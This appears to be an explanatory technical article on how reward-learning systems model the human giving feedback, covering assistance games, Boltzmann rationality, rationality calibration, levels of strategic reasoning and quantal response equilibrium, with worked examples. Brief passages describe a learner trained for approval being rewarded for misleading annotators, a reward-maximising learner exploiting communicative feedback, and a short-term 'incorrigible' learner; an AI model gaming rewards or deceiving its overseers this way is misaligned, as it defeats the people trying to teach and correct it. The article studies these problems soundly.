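# Boundedly rational models of the human in reward-learning games

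## The game between a feedback giver and a learner

In reward learning, an AI system infers its goal from human feedback, such as demonstrations, ratings, comparisons between two results, or corrections. Designers use this approach because people are bad at writing goals down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, is a form of reward learning. Annotators say which responses they prefer, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

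To infer what a person wants from what she did, a learner needs a human model, which is an account of how a person with given wants would behave. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older practice of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, usually assumes that the person is doing the task more or less competently, as if no one were learning from her. Someone who knows that a system is learning from her has a reason to behave differently, because her choices also determine what the system will believe. A well-designed learner should allow for this, and she may in turn take the learner's adjustment into account, so the two are players in a game.

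A model of the human in such a game has to include assumptions about how noisily she chooses and how many steps ahead she reasons about the learner. Boltzmann rationality assumes that she chooses noisily and does not reason about the learner at all. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose noisily and correctly predict each other's noise. In level-k reasoning, each player responds to an opponent who reasons exactly one step less. In a cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the types who reason fewer steps than she does.

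### Doing a task and showing it

People behave differently when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) gave participants a grid with three possible goal locations and told them which one held the reward. Half earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. When one route revealed the goal more clearly than another, participants paid for their partner's performance took it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those paid for reaching the goal. In another experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Those who were only doing the task walked efficiently to the end, while those who were showing it walked over several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them, which would look clumsy to an observer who did not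 know they were teaching.

The learner in those experiments was another person. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested the same thing with an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Across five experiments, participants who knew that their answers would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, whether or not they stood to benefit. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the sums ranged from $1 to $6, the groups had roughly 200 to 300 people, and players sought a fair share even when it cost them money.

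People who know they are training an AI do not always change their behaviour, however. In a follow-up, *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let participants read how their data would train the AI. Most chose not to. Those who agreed to the training without reading behaved much like people who had not been told about it, and only those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. A single dataset can therefore mix people who adjust their behaviour for the learner with people who don't. Even those who adjust may not be calculating much. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had participants train an AI that would later respond to proposals. A participant who planned ahead could accept low offers during training and profit later from an AI that had learned to accept them. Participants rejected the unfair offers anyway, which the researchers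 interpreted as intuition more than planning.

### The game and its payoffs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the situation its standard formal statement, the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
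- a set of actions for the human and another for the learner;
- a reward function R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that only the human observes;
- a prior, P₀, over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a draw from P₀. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. In the original definition they act at the same time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first and the learner respond to what it has seen, which makes the signalling easier to follow.

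The shared payoff keeps the learner from copying the human's desires. A robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that she wants coffee should help her get it, not want coffee itself. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach, even though teaching isn't part of the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the learner watches, and the learner then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

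Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she makes two staples if she considers only her own output. A learner that expects her to choose this way concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the learner concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the learner's. In the optimal equilibrium of this example, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert working in isolation would do so only at 0.5.

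This common interest removes any motive to mislead, but the players still have to learn to understand each other. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated version of the game in which each round consists of one human action and one response, and the human's goal may change between rounds. Her action has to both earn reward and convey her goal, and the two players must settle on a shared code by watching each other. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the size of the game. The researchers proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would have earned in the long run.

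One way around the difficulty is to fix a model of the human and train the learner to respond to it as well as possible. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero* for house-building in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had handled around ten. Their simulated human, working alone, placed or broke blocks 200 times and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, it did so 158 times, and 80% of the house was finished. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. How well the approach works depends on how closely the fixed model resembles the people the assistant later helps.

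Interests can also conflict. An RLHF system typically pools the judgements of many annotators, and an annotator may care more about influencing the result in her favour than about reporting her preferences accurately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that RLHF with noisy annotators is not strategyproof, so an annotator can gain by misreporting her preferences. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the result, an annotator can steer the trained system by adjusting how often she picks each option. Designers can use methods that make honest reporting worthwhile, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these methods give up some quality in the final policy.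 The assistance game assumes there is no such conflict by giving both players the same payoff. That assumption is a reasonable idealisation for a person with her own household robot, but much less safe for a pool of annotators with different politics.

### The two jobs of a human model

The first job of a human model is to interpret feedback. The model supplies P(*f* | θ), the probability that a human whose reward is θ would give feedback *f*, and Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the reward:

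P(θ | *f*) = P(*f* | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(*f* | θ′) P(θ′)

Here P(θ) is the learner's belief before the feedback, and the sum in the denominator runs over every reward the learner considers possible. Many models of the human define P(*f* | θ) so that an option's probability rises exponentially with its value.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the rule with a robot that may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A human demonstrates one of two routes. If the grass is allowed, both routes suit her equally well and she takes each with probability 1/2. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. If the robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The size of this update depends on what she would have done had the grass been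 allowed, which the robot did not see and can only predict from its model of the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the general point that the learner's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action.

The second job of a human model is to predict how feedback will change in response to what the learner does. A learner that plans ahead needs this prediction because its actions affect what the human does next. In the house-building study, the assistant sometimes built walls too tall. When the human broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. To plan for such exchanges, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the human's actions and used those predictions to search through possible futures. The same action may also earn praise early in training and indifference later, because human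 trainers judge improvement against the learner's current behaviour, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A learner can predict feedback perfectly and still miss what the teacher means by it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, imagine an owner who gives her dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. She means each biscuit as a sign that the step was right, but a dog that wants only biscuits will keep walking back along the path and forward again without ever going in. Across three sets of experiments, people training virtual dogs showed a strong bias towards this communicative feedback, even though a reward-maximising learner could exploit it.

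RLHF has a version of the same problem. Annotators can be wrong about which response helped them, and a system trained for their approval is then rewarded for misleading them. An assistance game ties the learner's payoff to the true reward, so fooling the human does not by itself raise that payoff. But in the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the learner never observes the true reward and has to judge its success through its model of the human. Whether changing the feedback itself raises the learner's expected payoff therefore depends partly on that model. Researchers can trace this dependence with influence diagrams, which are graphs of what a decision can affect.

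### Depth

The grass example assumed that the human paid no attention to the robot. Relaxing that assumption one step at a time gives a chain of players. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's numbering, used here, humans have even numbers and learners have odd ones.

H0, the literal human, acts on her reward without considering what the learner will infer. When the grass is allowed, she chooses at random and walks on it half the time. R1, the literal learner, is the robot that arrived at 2/3. It assumes that H0 produced whatever behavior it sees.

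H2, the pedagogic human, assumes the learner is R1 and chooses her feedback for its effect on R1. If the grass is allowed, she deliberately walks on it so that R1 will know. R3, the pragmatic learner, interprets feedback as if it came from H2. When R3 sees someone keep to the pavement, it reasons that she would have walked on the grass had it been allowed, so its belief that the grass is forbidden goes to 1. Only the assumed depth of the human's reasoning has changed, since the demonstration and the prior are the same as before.

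The chain can continue past R3, with an H4 who teaches R3 and an R5 that interprets H4. Milli and Dragan number the first four players H0, R0, H1 and R1, so the pragmatic learner, R3 here, is their R1. This difference is easy to miss when comparing papers.

Depth of reasoning is separate from both noise and motive. An H2 can pick the most informative demonstration every time or only somewhat more often than the others. An annotator who works out what a system will infer from her ratings, and uses them to push it towards her own politics, reasons at the same depth as a helpful teacher but has a different payoff.

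### A game with four blocks

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a game small enough to work through by hand. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and only the human knows which. She does not care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so long as it is upright. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The robot learns nothing about the goal from them, because any first placement was as good as any other and both shapes include a block above the first.

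Two blocks remain. The human places one, either beside the stack or on top of it. The learner sees where she put it and places the last block, with the same two options. Goal A requires both blocks to be beside the stack, while Goal B requires one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the shared payoff and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

| Human's block | Goal A, learner plays side | Goal A, learner plays top | Goal B, learner plays side | Goal B, learner plays top |
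|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Top | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the learner's prior vary. For example, the learner could assign probability 0.2 to goal A and 0.8 to goal B, and the human could know this. Two players who both knew the goal could earn 2 whether it was A or B. But the learner can infer the goal only from its prior, the position of one block, and its assumptions about the person who placed it.

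## Boltzmann rationality: noisy choice without strategy

Boltzmann rationality gives the literal human, H0, a precise rule for making mistakes. She usually picks a good option and sometimes a worse one. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), this is still the most common model of human feedback in reward learning. If her reward is θ and v(*c*; θ) is the value of option *c* under that reward, she chooses *c* with probability

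P(*c* | θ) = exp(β v(*c*; θ)) / Σ_c′ exp(β v(*c*′; θ))

where the sum runs over all her options. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly her choices follow value. If one option is worth 1 more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 3. She errs most often when two values are close. At β = 0 she ignores value and chooses at random. As β goes to infinity she always takes a best option, and if several tie for best she picks among them with equal probability.

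### Where the exponential comes from

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, under which an option's probability is its share of the total desirability of all the options. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the Boltzmann rule. The axiom doesn't explain why the function should be exponential, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a derivation that starts from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough.

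Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best available option. Many probability distributions fit that fact. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would build in information the observer doesn't have. The problem is then to choose probabilities p(*c*) that maximise the entropy −Σ p(*c*) log p(*c*), subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected value Σ p(*c*) v(*c*) equals the best value minus ε. With a multiplier β on the second constraint and μ on the first, setting the derivative to zero gives

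−log p(*c*) − 1 + β v(*c*) + μ = 0

so p(*c*) is proportional to exp(β v(*c*)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on expected value, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For two options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.1 means that the person picks the worse option one time in ten, which gives β = ln 9, or about 2.2. A shortfall of 0.25 gives about 1.1, and a shortfall of 0.5 is random choice, with β = 0. Anyone who does worse than that has a negative β and systematically prefers the worse option.

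The maximum-entropy derivation justifies the Boltzmann formula as a cautious guess by someone who knows only a person's average performance. It isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow this pattern. The derivation also takes the list of options as given, and entropy depends on how that list divides up what the person could do.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

With only two options, dividing through by the numerator turns the formula into

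P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v₁ − v₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons and the usual basis for training reward models on comparisons. As *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes, developers train a reward function by minimising cross-entropy. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the option the person picked. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred options relative to rejected ones.

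Jeon and colleagues showed that many other kinds of feedback fit the same formula once the designer specifies the set of options the human was choosing from, which she may never have seen written down, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) but not a shove or the press of a button.

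| Feedback | The human's options | What the learner scores for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned trajectory, bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
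| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

A person who corrects a robot by pushing its arm acts at one moment but presumably cares about the whole movement, so the grounding maps her push to a full trajectory. The learner moves the point she touched to its new position and smoothly deforms the rest of the original trajectory, keeping the endpoints fixed. It then treats her push as a noisy choice of the resulting trajectory over those that other pushes would have produced.

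If each piece of feedback is independent given the reward, the learner can multiply the probabilities, with a separate β for each type of feedback. At infinite β the probabilities become hard constraints. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this limit for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where every type of feedback gives a set of linear inequalities on the weights. A comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two, and a demonstration makes many such cuts at once because it beats every alternative trajectory. But the designer has to guess the alternatives to a demonstration, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward.

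The label "without strategy" fits spoken instructions poorly. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues value each instruction by the average reward of the trajectories consistent with it. This amounts to having the speaker choose her words for their effect on a literal listener, which is already the reasoning of H2. The exponential rule describes noise, and a modeller can apply it to a player with any depth of strategic reasoning. For the other feedback in the table, though, the value of the human's options depends only on the task.

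### The literal reading of the block game

In the four-block game, only goal B has a place for a block on top. The learner's prior belief in A is b = 0.2. H0 considers only whether her own block is correct. Under A, "side" is worth 1 to her and "top" is worth −1, so she plays side with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). Under B, both placements are correct, so she plays each half the time, whatever β is. The literal learner, R1, then uses Bayes' rule to reach the following beliefs.

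| Assumed β | Probability of "side" if the goal is A | R1's belief in A after "side" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1/3 |

The last row is the limit b / (b + (1 − b)/2), which simplifies to 2b/(1 + b). At a belief of 1/3, R1's expected reward is 2/3 for placing its own block at the side and 4/3 for placing it on top, so it places the block on top and completes B. If the human wanted A, the pair earns 0 instead of 2.

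She can't prevent this by playing top herself. A highly rational H0 would never do that under A, so R1 becomes certain of B, puts its block at the side, and completes B again. The same thing happens whenever the prior on A is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that no human action prevents the wrong shape in that range, and they call such a learner incorrigible in the short term. At b = 0.2 the pair still earns 1.6 on average, because B is the goal four times out of five. A designer who looked only at average performance might therefore not notice the problem.

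Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved a version for any number of goals, which they call an inference ceiling. Let n(θ) be the number of actions that tie for best under goal θ when the human acts alone. As the assumed β goes to infinity, R1's belief in θ after an action becomes proportional to b(θ)/n(θ) if the action is among the best for θ, and zero otherwise. The belief therefore stays below 1 whenever the action is also best under another goal with nonzero prior probability.

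With two goals, an action that is best under both can multiply the odds of A against B by at most n(B)/n(A). In the block game that factor is 2, which takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. The same limit applied to the robot in the grass example, which stopped at 2/3. If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, the factor is 1 and the learner learns nothing, as happened with the first block.

Modelling the human as more rational cannot raise the ceiling, because a higher β only makes inferior choices rarer. Under goal B neither placement is inferior, so H0 has no reason to favour one. A human who knows that the learner is watching does have a reason to favour one, and a pragmatic learner that takes this into account can exceed the ceiling.

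### What a wrong β does

Outside such ties, β strongly affects how much a learner concludes from each choice, yet designers have often left it at 1 or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it.

If a person values one result 1 unit above another and her true β is 1, she will pick the worse one about 27% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives that mistake a probability of only 0.7%, so when it happens the learner shifts sharply towards rewards under which the choice was correct. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the assumed β is too low, the learner updates too little and stays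 uncertain, which is usually a less harmful error.

In the simulations, a learner had to infer which colours of grid square a person valued, from a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards. The simulated person first gave feedback in a calibration phase for rewards the learner already knew, which left β as the only unknown. Using the fitted β worked nearly as well as using the true one, but the default of 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies.

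Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who did not follow the Boltzmann rule. It reduced the damage from short-sightedness and from attending only to the most intense moment of an experience, but it did not help with optimism, where the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner that knew the true bias often did far better than one with a fitted β, so fitting β corrects only part of a systematic error.

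Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, who answered comparisons easily but had to give demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, but the result matches the simulations.

The advice to err toward a low β applies to interpreting feedback and is less safe for deciding what to ask. Jeon and colleagues found that a learner should request demonstrations first and comparisons later, but their simulated human made no errors. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when β is low, because a noisy person choosing among thousands of trajectories will often show one that reveals little. In one test, where the simulated person was much more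 reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, a learner that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and asked worse questions.

### Why choices alone do not reveal β

A learner cannot avoid calibration by estimating β along with the reward, because the formula contains only the product of β and differences in value. If every reward doubles and β halves, the predicted choices stay the same. Someone who picks one option 88% of the time may therefore have a strong preference and choose noisily, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) allows each person her own β, and can then estimate only the product of that β and her reward parameter. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that even with β fixed, comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant.

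Adding annotators does not solve this. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that if annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the ratios between their βs but not the common scale. For example, the comparisons can show that one annotator's β is twice another's, but not whether the values are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. The sign is also ambiguous, because reversing the signs of the reward and every β leaves each prediction unchanged. The data therefore fit honest annotators and a group who all answer backwards equally well.

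Hosseini and colleagues break that tie by starting from a blank reward and letting the majority of annotators set its direction. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, their method found the right direction in all 200 runs and then used the adversary's answers in reverse. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, it found the wrong direction every time.

For many purposes the missing scale is harmless, since doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. For the same reason, a reward model that is free to rescale its scores can compensate for a wrong β without changing the ranking. The learner in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations had less room to compensate because its list of rewards was fixed. A wrong β also matters when a learner combines sources of different reliability, or weighs the reward against something with its own scale, such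 as the burden of interrupting someone with a question. Researchers can recover the scale by calibrating on a known reward, but this requires people to pursue a goal they have been given, which Ghosal and colleagues concede may be difficult outside the laboratory.

### Lowering β for biased answers

A single β also treats all of a person's answers as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate value for each answer. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is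 then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how abruptly β drops around it. A comparison that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the reward model. The judge rates the answer and not the question, so someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right keeps her full influence.

The larger of their two tests used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and Horter and colleagues constructed the preference labels so that three out of four favoured the biased answer. They then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters. The language model answered 67.6% of 2,900 held-out questions correctly, up from 42.4% before this training. Training on the same labels with a fixed β cut accuracy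 to about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, and a random β for each question did no better. It is unsurprising that no fixed value helped, since a constant β mostly rescales the reward, while their method works by giving some comparisons less weight than others.

The method reached 82.7% with equal numbers of correct and biased labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one. In a much smaller test with 205 questions, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values.

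These numbers depend heavily on the judge, because when most labels are wrong, the labels cannot indicate which answers are right. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The questions also had known correct answers, and no human annotators took part. On a question of taste or politics, it is much less clear what would entitle a judge to discount someone's preference, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism.

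*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) divides β even more finely, with the robot assigning a separate coefficient to each feature of each comparison. A coefficient of zero means that the person did not notice that feature, so the robot cannot infer from her answer whether she cares about it.

### Duplicates and habits

One fault that remains whatever value β takes is that near-duplicate options distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose two routes to a goal, left and right, are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. Now add two more equally good routes on the right, nearly identical to the existing one. The predicted chance of going left falls to 0.25, although the person's real decision is still between left and right.

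Bobu and colleagues tested this with a simple grid and 77 participants. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When a separate group saw three similar routes on the right, 41% went left, whereas the Boltzmann formula had predicted 23%. Their proposed alternative, LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options surround it. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%. However, only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the study cannot rule out a smaller effect from duplicates.

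A reward learner that predicts people's choices badly will also draw bad inferences from them. If it wrongly expects few people to go left, it will infer too much from the choice of someone who does. The inference ceiling also depends on how the designer counts options. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by treating all equivalent placements as a single action. If the learner instead counted the four sides of the stack as four separate actions, goal A would have four best actions and goal B five. After seeing a block at the side, its belief in A would then rise from 0.2 to only 0.24 instead of 1/3, even though the human and the task were the same.

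The other fault is that Boltzmann rationality treats each error as independent of earlier ones, although people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the learner already knows that she only wants to get to the office quickly, the standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. If the learner is trying to infer her reward, it overcounts the evidence, treating four repetitions of one habit as four independent signs that she likes route A. If one day's choice favours this conclusion by 3 to 1, the learner takes four days' choices to favour it by 81 to 1.

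Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every state. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person has policy π with probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the average total reward that π earns. Better policies are still more likely than worse ones, but the person keeps the policy she has. Her actions are therefore evidence about her policy, so after she has taken route A for a few days, the model predicts that she will take it again.

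There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy, rewarding it for policies that were successful and varied. They tested the result on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. An assistant trained with it cooperated better with a simulated human than one trained with the Boltzmann model, although giving the assistant a memory of the human's earlier moves made little difference.

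The reward was known in all these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring an unknown reward to later work. Their results still count against using the standard model for that inference, since a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known is a poor tool for inferring the reward from behaviour.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, called for models of feedback that vary with the person and the context and that change over the course of an interaction. They thought simple models had survived mainly because such models keep the learning problem manageable. The policy distribution allows for differences between people, but it holds each person's policy fixed while the learner infers it. It therefore can't represent someone who changes her policy after seeing what the learner has inferred about her.

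## Quantal response equilibrium: noisy players who predict each other

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps the exponential rule for noisy choice but changes the values that go into it. A Boltzmann-rational human values an option by what it does for the task, whereas in a QRE she values it by what she will earn on average once the learner has responded. She correctly predicts that response, including how often the learner will make a mistake, and the learner predicts her choices equally well. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the concept by applying statistical models of individual choice to games. "Quantal" is a statistical term for a choice among separate options.

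### The definition and what it asks of a person

Let σᵢ(*c*) be the probability that player *i* chooses option *c*, and let uᵢ(*c*, σ₋ᵢ) be her expected payoff from *c* when the other players choose with probabilities σ₋ᵢ. In the usual version, logit QRE, every player's probabilities satisfy

σᵢ(*c*) = exp(β uᵢ(*c*, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ_c′ exp(β uᵢ(*c*′, σ₋ᵢ))

This looks like the Boltzmann formula, but its right-hand side contains the other players' probabilities, which in turn depend on σᵢ, so we can't evaluate it directly. A solution is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the formulas map to itself. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one always exists. As β grows without limit, the solutions approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

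*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) applies the definition to an experiment in which two players earned nothing unless they chose different options. If they did, one option paid 6 and the other paid 2. In the Nash equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each chooses the 6 option with probability 0.75. Logit QRE with β = 0.4 predicts a probability of about 0.6, and participants chose that option 63% of the time. With the same β, logit QRE also comes close to the 20–25% of players who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory predicts that nobody will.

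This accuracy requires a strong assumption about what people know. A human giving feedback has to predict how the learner will change its belief and how often it will then act wrongly on that belief. The learner has to know how the human's choices would vary with every reward she might have. Players who meet repeatedly can learn this from experience instead of working it out by reasoning. Goeree and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a state in which nobody has anything left to learn about the others' behaviour. That is plausible for someone who has lived with a household robot for a year, but much less plausible for an annotator who rates a few hundred chatbot responses and never sees the system their ratings train.

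Reward learning usually needs a version of quantal response equilibrium for games in which one player moves after seeing what the other did. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) provides one by treating each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it. Each agent chooses noisily and allows for errors by the agents who move later. Every action has some chance of occurring, so the second player can always use Bayes' rule to form a belief about the first. McKelvey and Palfrey compared this version's predictions with the results of experiments on signalling games, where an informed player moves first and an uninformed one responds, much as in reward learning. The predictions matched the patterns in the data, even where they disagreed with a standard method for ruling out implausible equilibria.

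### Solving the block game

The four-block game is small enough to solve with a calculator. The learner initially assigns goal A a probability of 0.2, and both players now have the same β.

The learner's choice after "top" is easy. Under either goal, placing the last block at the side earns 2 more than placing it on top, so the learner does so with probability

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

After "side", the right response depends on the learner's belief in A, written *m*. Placing the last block at the side earns 4*m* − 2 more than placing it on top, so the learner does so with probability

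r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4*m* − 2)))

The human compares her own options using these two probabilities. If she wants A, "side" is worth 2(1 + r − t) more to her than "top". If she wants B, "top" is worth 2(r + t − 1) more than "side". Her probabilities of playing "side" under the two goals are therefore

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(1 + r − t)))

p_B = 1 / (1 + exp(2β(r + t − 1)))

Bayes' rule completes the system of equations with *m* = 0.2 p_A / (0.2 p_A + 0.8 p_B). We can solve the game by guessing *m*, using the formulas to compute a new *m*, and repeating until *m* stops changing.

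With β = 2, we start from a learner that draws no conclusion from "side", so *m* = 0.2. It responds to "side" by placing its block on top, but errs 8% of the time. Those errors give the human a slight preference. If she wants A, "side" earns her 0.17 on average and "top" earns −0.04, so she plays "side" 60% of the time. If she wants B, "side" earns 1.83 and "top" earns 1.96, so she plays "side" 44% of the time. "Side" is now weak evidence for A, and the belief rises to 0.26.

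| Round | Belief in A after "side" at the start | Learner answers "side" with side | Human plays "side" if she wants A | Human plays "side" if she wants B | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
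| 12 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The belief settles at 0.917. It settles at the same value when we start from the opposite extreme, a learner that takes "side" as proof of A. A higher current belief always produces a higher next belief, so any equilibrium must lie between the values reached from the two extremes. Those values are equal, so 0.917 is the only equilibrium.

A belief of 0.917 is far above the literal learner's maximum of 1/3, because a human who wants B now avoids "side". The pair earns an average of 1.92 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.6 for the highly rational literal human and her literal learner.

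### Two equilibria for the same players

When the players are more careful, at β = 5, the result depends on where the iteration starts, so they do not always do better. If it starts at *m* = 0.2, the learner answers "side" with side only 0.25% of the time. The human then plays "side" 50.6% of the time if she wants A and 49.4% if she wants B. The belief rises to 0.204 and stays there. If the iteration starts at *m* = 1, the belief settles at 0.9998. A third solution, at about 0.39, is unstable. A belief slightly below it falls to 0.20, and one slightly above it rises to nearly 1.

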